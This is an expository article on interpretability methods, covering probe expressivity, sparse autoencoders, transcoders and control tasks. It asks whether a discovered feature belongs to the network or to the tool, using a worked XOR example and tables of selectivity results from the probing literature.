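# Probe expressivity: does a discovered feature belong to the network or to the tool that found it?

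## The tools, and what it means for a feature to belong to the model

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks represent internally and how they turn inputs into outputs. Many of its tools are themselves trained models. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers inside a network. A probe's expressivity is the range of functions it can learn. If the numbers still carry the raw input, a very expressive probe can compute the property from it, so the probe's success may have little to do with the network. Researchers also train language models to describe a network's internal state in words, as well as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and the same doubt applies to what those tools find.

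### Activations, layers and neurons

A network processes its input in stages, or layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations. In a language model the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own activation vector at every layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which this vector is a running sum known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

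h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module, Attn, moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. σ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The block's neurons are the entries of σ(W₁h′ + b₁), so each neuron applies σ to one weighted sum of the activations plus an offset.

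Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions in the space of activations have to overlap. For large language models this is still a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are on and cancel. This decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare the features are. Whether the network "has" two features in one dimension therefore depends on which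 decoders we allow.

### The tools

A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b) from an activation h, where the softmax turns scores into probabilities over the possible labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare it with probes that have one or two hidden layers. The one-hidden-layer version is softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), with offsets left out. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. The training data are activations paired with labels for a property the researcher chose in advance. Hewitt and Liang warn that if the activations preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

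**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use this encoder, decoder and loss for an activation x:

- encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

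The rows of M are the dictionary's directions, and M usually has several times as many rows as x has entries. The vector c holds the amount of each direction in the sum. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus α times the sum of the entries of c, and this second term pushes most of those entries to zero. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every row because training could otherwise shrink the second term by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller. Training adjusts M and b on activations collected while the network processes a body of text.

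Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. People, or another language model, name a latent after looking at the texts on which it is active. Researchers often call latents "features", but that assumes they belong to the network, which is the question at issue. The word is better kept for structure in the network itself.

The design rests on beliefs about the network. The sparsity penalty makes sense if the network's features are rarely active. The encoder and decoder share the matrix M partly because Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be close to the one that defines it. Many later SAEs use separate matrices, and some also replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents.

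**Transcoders.** A transcoder describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as substitutes for MLP blocks. A transcoder is wider than the block it approximates, but few of its units are active at a time. The formulas are almost the same as an SAE's. The encoder computes z = σ(W_in h_in + b_in) from the block's input, and the decoder computes W_out z + b_out, but the target is now the block's output. The loss is again squared error plus a sparsity penalty. Training fits the transcoder's weights to input–output pairs recorded from the original block, whose weights stay fixed. A good fit means that the transcoder gives nearly the same outputs on that kind of input, but the loss doesn't measure whether it computes them the way the block does.

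In a **cross-layer transcoder** (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ by summing the contributions of the latents at layers 1 to ℓ. Each pair of a reading layer and a writing layer has its own decoder matrix, so a network with 20 layers needs 20 encoders and 210 decoders. All of them train together on the original network's activations to minimise the summed reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which grows with a latent's activity and with the combined size of its decoder vectors.

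Ameisen and colleagues then replace the network's MLP blocks with the CLT and study the resulting "replacement model". For a single prompt, they also freeze the attention patterns and add correction terms so that the replacement reproduces the original's activations exactly. They point out that even with an exact match, the two models may use different mechanisms. A replacement is called mechanistically faithful if it reaches a layer's outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original network.

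A **verbalizer** is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. In the crudest version, which needs no new training, the researcher inserts an activation into a prompt and lets an off-the-shelf model continue. LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues describe, fine-tunes the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. In a typical example, the activation comes from a prompt telling the target model to sound triumphant and full of hubris, the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the right answer mentions self-assured victory. An off-the-shelf language model writes the prompts and the question–answer pairs. This training only works where somebody already knows what the activation should contain.

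Natural language autoencoders are meant to remove that restriction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study, turns z back into an activation ĥ. Both get a warm start from supervised training on activations paired with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. The reconstructor then learns by regression to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes ordinary English as taking the place of an SAE's learned dictionary. The reconstruction objective does not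 require z to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start, and on a penalty for drifting from it, to keep the text interpretable.

### Two bits and their XOR

Suppose an activation consists of two independent random bits, a and b. The property of interest is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

| a | b | a XOR b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) |
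|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear classifier outputs 1 when ua + vb + c is positive, for some weights u and v and an offset c. To get all four inputs right, it needs u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. It also needs c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2c ≤ 0. The two sums contradict each other, so it gets at most three of the four right. It can get three by outputting 1 whenever at least one bit is 1, which is wrong only on the last row. A probe with two hidden neurons can get all four right by computing ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), the sum of the last two columns.

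Two networks can share this activation and differ only in their later layers. In the copying network, the later layers read a, ignore b, and output a. In the XOR network, the next MLP block contains the two neurons in the table, and the output is their sum. The expressive probe scores 100% on both networks, and the best linear probe gets three out of four on both. Each probe's scores must match because the probes use only the activations, which are identical. For the same reason, the two networks can't be told apart by an SAE trained at this layer, or by any other tool whose training and inputs go no further than this layer.

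### Decodable, accessible, used

The example pulls apart three claims that are easy to run together when somebody says that a network "represents" XOR.

A property is *decodable* if some function recovers it from the activations. XOR is decodable in both networks. This is a weak claim, because activations are computed from the input and add no information about it. A layer that passed its input along unchanged would make every computable property of that input decodable, including properties that no part of the network computes.

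A property is *accessible* if a function from a stated simple family recovers it. In both networks, XOR is accessible to functions with two hidden ReLU neurons but not to linear functions. A claim that a property is accessible is meaningless unless it names the family. A later refinement measures accessibility as the amount of information that a given family can use. One family's failure to recover a property is only weak evidence that the property is absent. For example, the two features stored in a single number were nearly perfectly recoverable with a ReLU but only half recoverable without one.

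The argument for simple families is that the tool should do nothing the network couldn't do. Shi and colleagues report a version of this argument for SAEs: if reading a representation takes a lengthy optimisation procedure, a network built from weighted sums and simple non-linearities may be unable to use it. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't single out linear functions, since the XOR network needs only one more MLP block to compute what the linear probe cannot. The probe could instead be allowed to be as expressive as the next MLP block. But that block typically has many more neurons than the activation has dimensions, and a probe of that size can learn many functions that the trained block doesn't compute. The choice of family therefore reflects what a network with this architecture could compute next, rather than what the trained network does compute, and the copying network could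 have computed XOR too.

A property is *used* if it is causally involved in the network's output. The XOR network uses XOR, but the copying network does not. Showing this takes an intervention, such as flipping b and seeing whether the output changes, because activations alone are not enough. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that definition, the copying network has no XOR feature, however well a probe scores. Shi and colleagues define features more loosely, as properties of the input that a layer encodes along particular directions, and treat causal use as a separate matter. Some disagreements about whether a network "has" a feature result from this difference in definitions.

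The three claims do not quite form a hierarchy in which use implies the other two. In the XOR network, XOR is used even though linear functions cannot access it at the layer in question. They can access it one layer later because of the computation the two neurons perform. Shi and colleagues, who distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, also warn against reading their levels as a chain of implications.

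### Did training put it there, and is it the only description?

Suppose a linear probe finds XOR one layer further on. It is natural to conclude that training taught the network to compute it. But consider a single neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. If a and b are still available in the residual stream, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

and the right-hand side is linear in the three available numbers. There is nothing special about this neuron. Any neuron whose response to the four inputs isn't itself a linear function of a and b (plus a constant) would do, and neurons with random weights often meet that condition. The point survives at scale. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem of Hänni and colleagues on layers that receive many bits at once: suitable random one-layer MLPs already make the AND of every pair of bits readable by a linear map, with an error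 that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Where AND and the bits themselves are linearly readable, so is XOR. To credit training with a structure, one therefore needs a null model, a version of the experiment with the structure of interest removed. The obvious one is the same network with random weights.

Whether a description is unique is a separate question, and it matters most for SAEs. Barez and colleagues state it formally. Suppose the activations arise as h = D\*z\* + ε, where D\* is the true dictionary, z\* contains the sparse amounts and ε is noise. The description is identifiable if training recovers D\* and z\*, except for the order and scale of the latents. Classical results guarantee this when the true directions overlap little, but there is no particular reason to expect little overlap when features are in superposition.

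The two bits show how it can go wrong. Train an SAE with three latents, and with separate encoder and decoder matrices, on the activations (a, b) of the copying network. One candidate dictionary has a latent for a, a latent for b and a spare that never fires. Another has three working latents:

- ReLU(a − b), which writes along (1, 0)
- ReLU(b − a), which writes along (0, 1)
- √2·ReLU(a + b − 1), which writes along (1, 1)/√2

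Both dictionaries reconstruct all four activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. When both bits are 1, the first dictionary has two active latents and a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while the second has one active latent and a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The penalties are equal on the other three inputs. Averaged over all four inputs, the penalty is 1 for the first dictionary and about 0.85 for the second, so the second has the lower loss. The second dictionary's first two latents add up to a XOR b. A researcher who found them might well conclude that the network computes XOR, even though it never reads b.

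### Where a finding can come from

If a tool reports structure that the network doesn't have in the sense intended, the structure came from somewhere else. There are three candidates.

One possible source of a discovered feature is the input data. Properties of text are often correlated, so a probe can succeed by detecting a correlate of its target. For example, Barez and colleagues mention that word frequency correlates with part of speech. In the two-bit example, suppose b is 0 in every text the researcher collected. Then a XOR b equals a, and a linear probe gets a perfect score on XOR by reading a. Verbalizers face a version of this problem that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. A model trained to predict the tokens near an activation can answer by rewriting the text being processed. Its description may then be accurate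 about the text but contain no information about what the network computed from it.

A feature can also come from the tool's own learning. The expressive probe computes XOR itself, from two bits that the network only stored. A probe can also memorise labels, which is why Hewitt and Liang test probes on labels assigned at random. Larger tools have more capacity to do both, and a verbalizer is an entire language model that has already learned a lot about which things usually occur together.

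The last is the tool's built-in assumptions. In the three-latent SAE, XOR came from the sparsity penalty. The data contained two independent bits, but describing them as three exclusive cases incurred a smaller penalty. More data or longer training would not have helped, because the wrong dictionary would still have had the lower loss. CLTs carry a similar risk. Their latents can write directly to distant layers, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common sparsity penalties can favor replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Natural language autoencoders are built on the assumption that whatever matters in an activation will fit into a few paragraphs of English.

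Running the tool on a network with random weights is a useful but limited check. If the tool finds the same structure there, training didn't produce it, but the comparison doesn't show whether it came from the data, the tool's learning or the tool's assumptions. If the tool finds the structure only in the trained network, the network may still not use it. For example, training may well have given the copying network a clear representation of b in an earlier layer, even though its output depends only on a.

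## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang change the probe's task rather than randomising the network's weights. They train the same kind of probe a second time on the same activations, but with random labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have done at least some of the learning itself.

### Building a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word carries one of 45 tags. The construction relies on the difference between a word type, such as the vocabulary entry "run", and its tokens, the individual occurrences of "run" in the text. It goes as follows:

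1. For each word type, draw a tag at random, independently of all other types. The draw follows the tag frequencies in the real data, so common tags stay common.
2. Give that tag to every token of the type, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws the adverb tag, it is an adverb in "a run" and in "they run".
3. Train a fresh probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

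The labels have to be consistent within a type. If every token got its own random tag, nothing a probe memorised in training would help on new sentences, and all probes would score at chance. Some later studies use such controls. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border, and permuted the labels for the control. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six language models, so selectivity was roughly accuracy minus one half. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffled labels brought a three-way probe down to 0.332 on average. Chance performance on these controls is a useful check that the evaluation isn't broken, but it doesn't measure a probe's capacity to memorise, since a probe with enormous capacity would also score at chance.

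Consistency also sets a ceiling on control accuracy. A probe can learn a type's random tag only if the type occurred in the training data. The ceiling is therefore the share of test tokens with familiar types, plus correct guesses on the rest. If 95% of test tokens are familiar and 10% of guesses are right, the ceiling is 95.5%. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters is optimal. It returns the label seen in training, or the most frequent label if the word is new.

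The second task is dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must identify each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control task assigns each word type one of three rules with equal probability: attach the word to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. A random position would not work as a label because sentences differ in length.

### Probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran most of their experiments on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that passes word vectors through two recurrent layers. The table gives percentages. For dependencies, a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, replaces the linear one. "Default" means hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout. "Tuned" means settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for both high accuracy and high selectivity.

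| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependencies | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear/bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear/bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
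| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Linear/bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

On tagging, the hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. These numbers give little evidence that the more expressive probe found something in ELMo that the linear probe missed. The linear probe can also fit arbitrary labels, since it gets 71.2% of random tags right.

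The dependency results are less clear-cut. Probes with hidden layers are three to five points more accurate on the real task than the default bilinear probe, which suggests that some information about sentence structure is present but not in bilinear form. The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table lists 6.6 for that probe and 16.7 for the bilinear probe with dropout. The default probe's advantage in selectivity is therefore much smaller than the text suggests.

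Dropout sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units, here 40%, to zero at each training step. It was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer tagging probes. One likely reason is that dropout reduces overfitting, where a model does well on training data and badly on new data. The control task produces little overfitting, because a tag memorised for "run" is also correct for every new occurrence of "run".

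Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. It lowered the one-hidden-layer tagging probe's accuracy by 12 points on the control task and 0.1 on the real one. Ten units are apparently enough to tell real parts of speech apart, but they leave little room to memorise thousands of unrelated word–tag pairs. Even so, this small probe memorised more than the full linear probe. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tagging, but on dependencies it greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. A suitable weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped on both tagging and dependencies.

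The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But it often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe correctly tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and then combined them. If so, the probe computed the combination rather than reading it from the network, as with XOR in the two-bit example.

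Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear tagging probe scores 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, and earlier studies had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that word identity, which helps with tagging, is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input. The one-hidden-layer probe shows the same reversal (4.5 against 8.8). The paper calls the pattern consistent across all probes, but in its table the bilinear dependency probe is slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

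### The older baseline: an untrained network

Before control tasks, the usual check was to run the probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using recurrent networks and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also varied the amount of labelled data used to train the probe. The table shows the best layer's tagging accuracy in each case, alongside a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag without using the network.

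| Probe's training data | Untrained network | Best trained network | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 79.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network seems to add only about three points. With 1% of the data, it adds fifteen, and the untrained network does worse than the word-only baseline. The pattern was the same on a harder task with 1,327 possible tags. Zhang and Bowman hypothesised that activations in an untrained network still reveal which words are nearby, so a probe with plenty of data can memorise word combinations and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. This supports the hypothesis and means that the trained networks' advantage on tagging can't come from preserving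 the words better.

A random-weight baseline changes the network rather than the task, so it can lead to a different conclusion from a control task. Hewitt and Liang ran their probes on a version of ELMo with untrained recurrent layers on top of the original word vectors. The one-hidden-layer tagging probe's accuracy was 97.1 on this version and 97.0 on ELMo's real second layer, so by accuracy alone the real layer seemed to have learned nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained version and 8.8 for the real one. The probe reached nearly the same accuracy on the real layer even though memorising was harder there, and Hewitt and Liang infer that it must have relied on something ELMo had learned.

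The result depends on which parts of the baseline are random. Hewitt and Liang's baseline used trained word vectors and left only the layers above them untrained. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the baseline's token embeddings on the probing task itself and keeps the transformer blocks random. It counts information as "emergent" from pre-training only if the pre-trained network beats this baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for turning such comparisons into formal hypothesis tests. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with above-chance accuracy from a BERT model with entirely random weights. Testing probes against randomised networks removed some false discoveries and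 made the remaining effects considerably smaller. The paper also suggests less random baselines, such as a network with a single block reset or a partly trained checkpoint. It cites similar false positives for sparse autoencoders.

### What the argument assumes

The case for selectivity can be put in three steps:

1. The network does not encode random labels, so control accuracy measures what the probe memorises.
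2. A probe that can memorise the control task may have solved the real task that way too, so high accuracy with low selectivity is weak evidence about the network.
3. High accuracy with high selectivity reflects a linguistic property of the activations.

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, even though the network has no access to the random labels. To use a memorised label, the probe must first identify the word, and how easy that is depends on the network. If control accuracy measured only the probe, the same linear probe would get the same score on every network and layer. In Hewitt and Liang's results, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 75.7 on the untrained version of ELMo, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second.

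Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more dramatic case. They placed 200 trainable vectors in front of GPT-2's input and read the tag from its next-token prediction, with no classifier on top. They compared this prompting probe with a linear probe and a multilayer one, on both the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Probe | Tagging, GPT-2 | Control, GPT-2 | Selectivity, GPT-2 | Tagging, random weights | Control, random weights |
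|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three probes by selectivity but best by the random-weight baseline, because on the random copy it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, since it fell for all three probes when they randomised GPT-2. They tentatively suggest that prompting does poorly on the random model because its vectors work by steering computation inside the network's layers, and a random model's computation is only noise.

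Their conclusion about control accuracy seems right, but their claim that prompting learns little on its own is less convincing. The tags in the control task were random and GPT-2's weights did not change, so training could have stored the word–tag pairs only in the 200 vectors. A probe that gets 74% of random tags right has memorised a great deal. The test with random weights shows that the probe needs a trained language model to do this, not that it learns little. Control accuracy also fell on the random GPT-2, which is odd because untrained recurrent networks were the easiest to memorise from. Whatever the explanation, random weights do not provide a fixed standard of difficulty across architectures.

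In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) show that selectivity has nearly the same error as a rival criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, which randomises the activations rather than the labels. Their derivation makes the same assumption, that the control labels are independent of the activations. This assumption fails whenever the activations reveal the word, because the word determines the label.

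Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise random labels, but the probe trained on the real task has different weights and may have found a different solution. The ELMo experiments give some evidence that it did. A tagging probe with 10 hidden units was practically as accurate as one with 1,000, so the larger probe's extra room for memorising can't have been essential to its score. Memorising one tag per word is also not enough to reach 97%, since that strategy reaches at most 89.9% in Zhang and Bowman's data. The remaining points require context, which a probe might get from the network's own analysis of the sentence or by memorising combinations of neighbouring words. A control task with one label per word type does not test for the latter.

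Low selectivity can also mean that the real task is harder than the control. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint of both models for two of the twelve properties: a word's distance from its grammatical parent and its depth in the sentence tree. They attribute this to word identity being easy to read linearly, whereas distance and depth depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity on these properties still rose steadily during training, so the negative values do not mean that the models learned nothing about them. It seems safer to compare selectivity across layers or checkpoints on one task than across tasks.

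A test set that contains only unfamiliar types inflates selectivity. For properties of word sequences, such as how often a pair of tokens occurs, Wang and colleagues split the data so that no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probe therefore could not learn the values assigned to the test sequences, and its score (the share of variance explained) was negative, meaning that it did worse than predicting the average. Because selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, it was higher than the real probe's score.

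A control task may be unnecessary if the training and test data share no words or tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes this argument for probes that count how often a given letter occurs in a word. Its data is split this way, so memorised counts don't help on the test data. The linear probes still exceeded 80% accuracy in most layers. Such a split guards against memorising words better than subtracting control-task accuracy does, but it isn't possible for every property. For instance, many function words are too common to keep out of either half of a corpus of ordinary sentences.

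Hewitt and Liang claim only that a selective probe is informative about the representation. High selectivity does not show that the network uses what the probe found. In the two-bit example, each probe is as selective on the copying network as on the XOR network, though only the XOR network uses XOR. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used controlled synthetic tests to show that probes can extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task does not require it.

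In the letter-counting study, which used ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to the large majority of counting questions, and LLaMA-3.2-3B answered almost at random. Yet a probe could decode the correct count from their activations at earlier layers, even on questions the models got wrong. The probe could not have memorised the counts, because the test words were new to it, so the activations contained information that did not determine the models' answers.

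A probe can have high selectivity even if it has found only a correlate of its target. The control task's random labels are unrelated to the correlate, so a probe that relies on it would do well on the real task and badly on the control.

### Controls for other confounds

Hewitt and Liang tied their random labels to word types because word identity is the obvious shortcut in tagging. Other experiments have different shortcuts, so they need different controls. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for benchmark questions that a model saw in training by comparing activations on two sets of questions. The sets can differ in superficial ways unrelated to training, so the study requires both a control task with random labels and a comparison with the best classifier that can be built from the surface differences alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) works with tasks that have a label at every position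 of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It swaps whole runs of labels between sequences, which preserves any tendency for certain labels to occur at certain positions. Its control probes never did noticeably better than guessing from position.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, needed to control for position as well. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of LLaMA's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. They then used a linear probe to predict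 the label from the activation.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating how far along an activation is, without detecting anything about whether it will help. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls against this:

- The origin control gives every position in the reasoning one fixed random label, at the same overall rate of successes as in the real data. This is Hewitt and Liang's construction with positions in place of word types.
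- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and which questions succeed there becomes random.

They score the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The figures are averages over the 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
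|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control, like the original control task, measures how well a probe could exploit position if the labels depended on nothing else. The within-position control measures how well a probe can do using position on labels with the real success rates, which is hardly better than chance. The within-position control is the better response to the worry about low selectivity because it estimates how much the shortcut contributes to the actual task. For tagging, the closest equivalent is the 89.9% that Zhang and Bowman got by giving each word its most frequent tag.

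Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but barely so for Qwen's probe on a causal judgement task. That probe had an AUROC of 0.524, a within-position selectivity of 0.042 and an origin selectivity of −0.021. Position alone doesn't explain the results of the other 49 probes, but a different shortcut could. Shuffling within a position mixes labels from different questions, so it destroys any connection the real labels have with the difficulty of the question. A probe that had only learned to recognise easy questions could generalise to new ones and would pass both controls. Ruling that out would require a third control that shuffles labels among the activations of a single question.

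## Information a probe can use, and what extraction costs

Selectivity penalises a probe for its capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* instead recommends using the most accurate probe available, however expressive it is.

### The case for the most powerful probe

The recommendation follows from a definition. If probing is supposed to find out how much the activations R reveal about a property Y, the natural measure is their mutual information:

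I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the entropy of the property, the average number of bits it takes to tell somebody the label if they know only how common each label is. H(Y | R) is the number of bits it takes if they also have the activations and can do any calculation with them. Nobody can compute H(Y | R) directly, but every probe gives an upper limit. If a probe assigns probability q(y | r) to the correct label, its log loss is −log₂ q(y | r), and the average log loss is

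H(Y | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, p, and is never negative. So H(Y) minus the probe's loss cannot exceed the mutual information, and a better probe gets closer to it. On this view it doesn't matter whether the probe "read" the property or "learned the task", because the definition of mutual information doesn't restrict how the property is computed from the activations.

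By the data-processing inequality, a network's activations can't contain more information about Y than the input sentence, because they are a function of that sentence. If no two sentences produce the same activations, an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same amount of information in every such network, and that amount would be a fact about the language. The paper accepts this conclusion, calls the search for syntax in activations "nonsensical" under its own definition, and asks for a formal account of how easy information is to extract.

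The uniqueness of activations was only an assumption at the time. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text-generating models but not the one used by BERT or ELMo. If the network's components are smooth and its initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one, at initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same activations in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, by running the network on candidate tokens until the activations matched.

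The theorem also holds for random weights, so mutual information doesn't distinguish a trained transformer from an untrained one. H(Y | R) is the same for both, and any difference between their probes' losses comes from the KL term. That term is an error when the goal is to estimate mutual information, but it is the only part of the loss that can show what training changed.

### Control functions

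The same paper proposes its own baseline, the control function. A control task keeps the activations and replaces the labels, whereas a control function c keeps the labels and replaces the activations with a simplified version, c(R). The paper's control functions throw away the context. They map each activation back to its word, and then map the word to a fixed vector. The vector comes either from fastText, a set of word vectors trained on text, or from a table that the probe learns for itself. The "gain" is the information that the full activation adds:

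G = I(R; Y) − I(c(R); Y) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

In practice this means training one probe on the activations and another on the word vectors, then subtracting the first probe's loss from the second's. The paper reports this comparison for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using the best of 50 multilayer probes each time. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT had a lower loss than fastText in only five languages. In English the entropy of the tags was 3.61 bits, and the remaining loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16. In Turkish the losses were 0.36 and 0.23, a gain of −0.13. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT had the lower loss in every language, but the gain was never more than 12% of the entropy.

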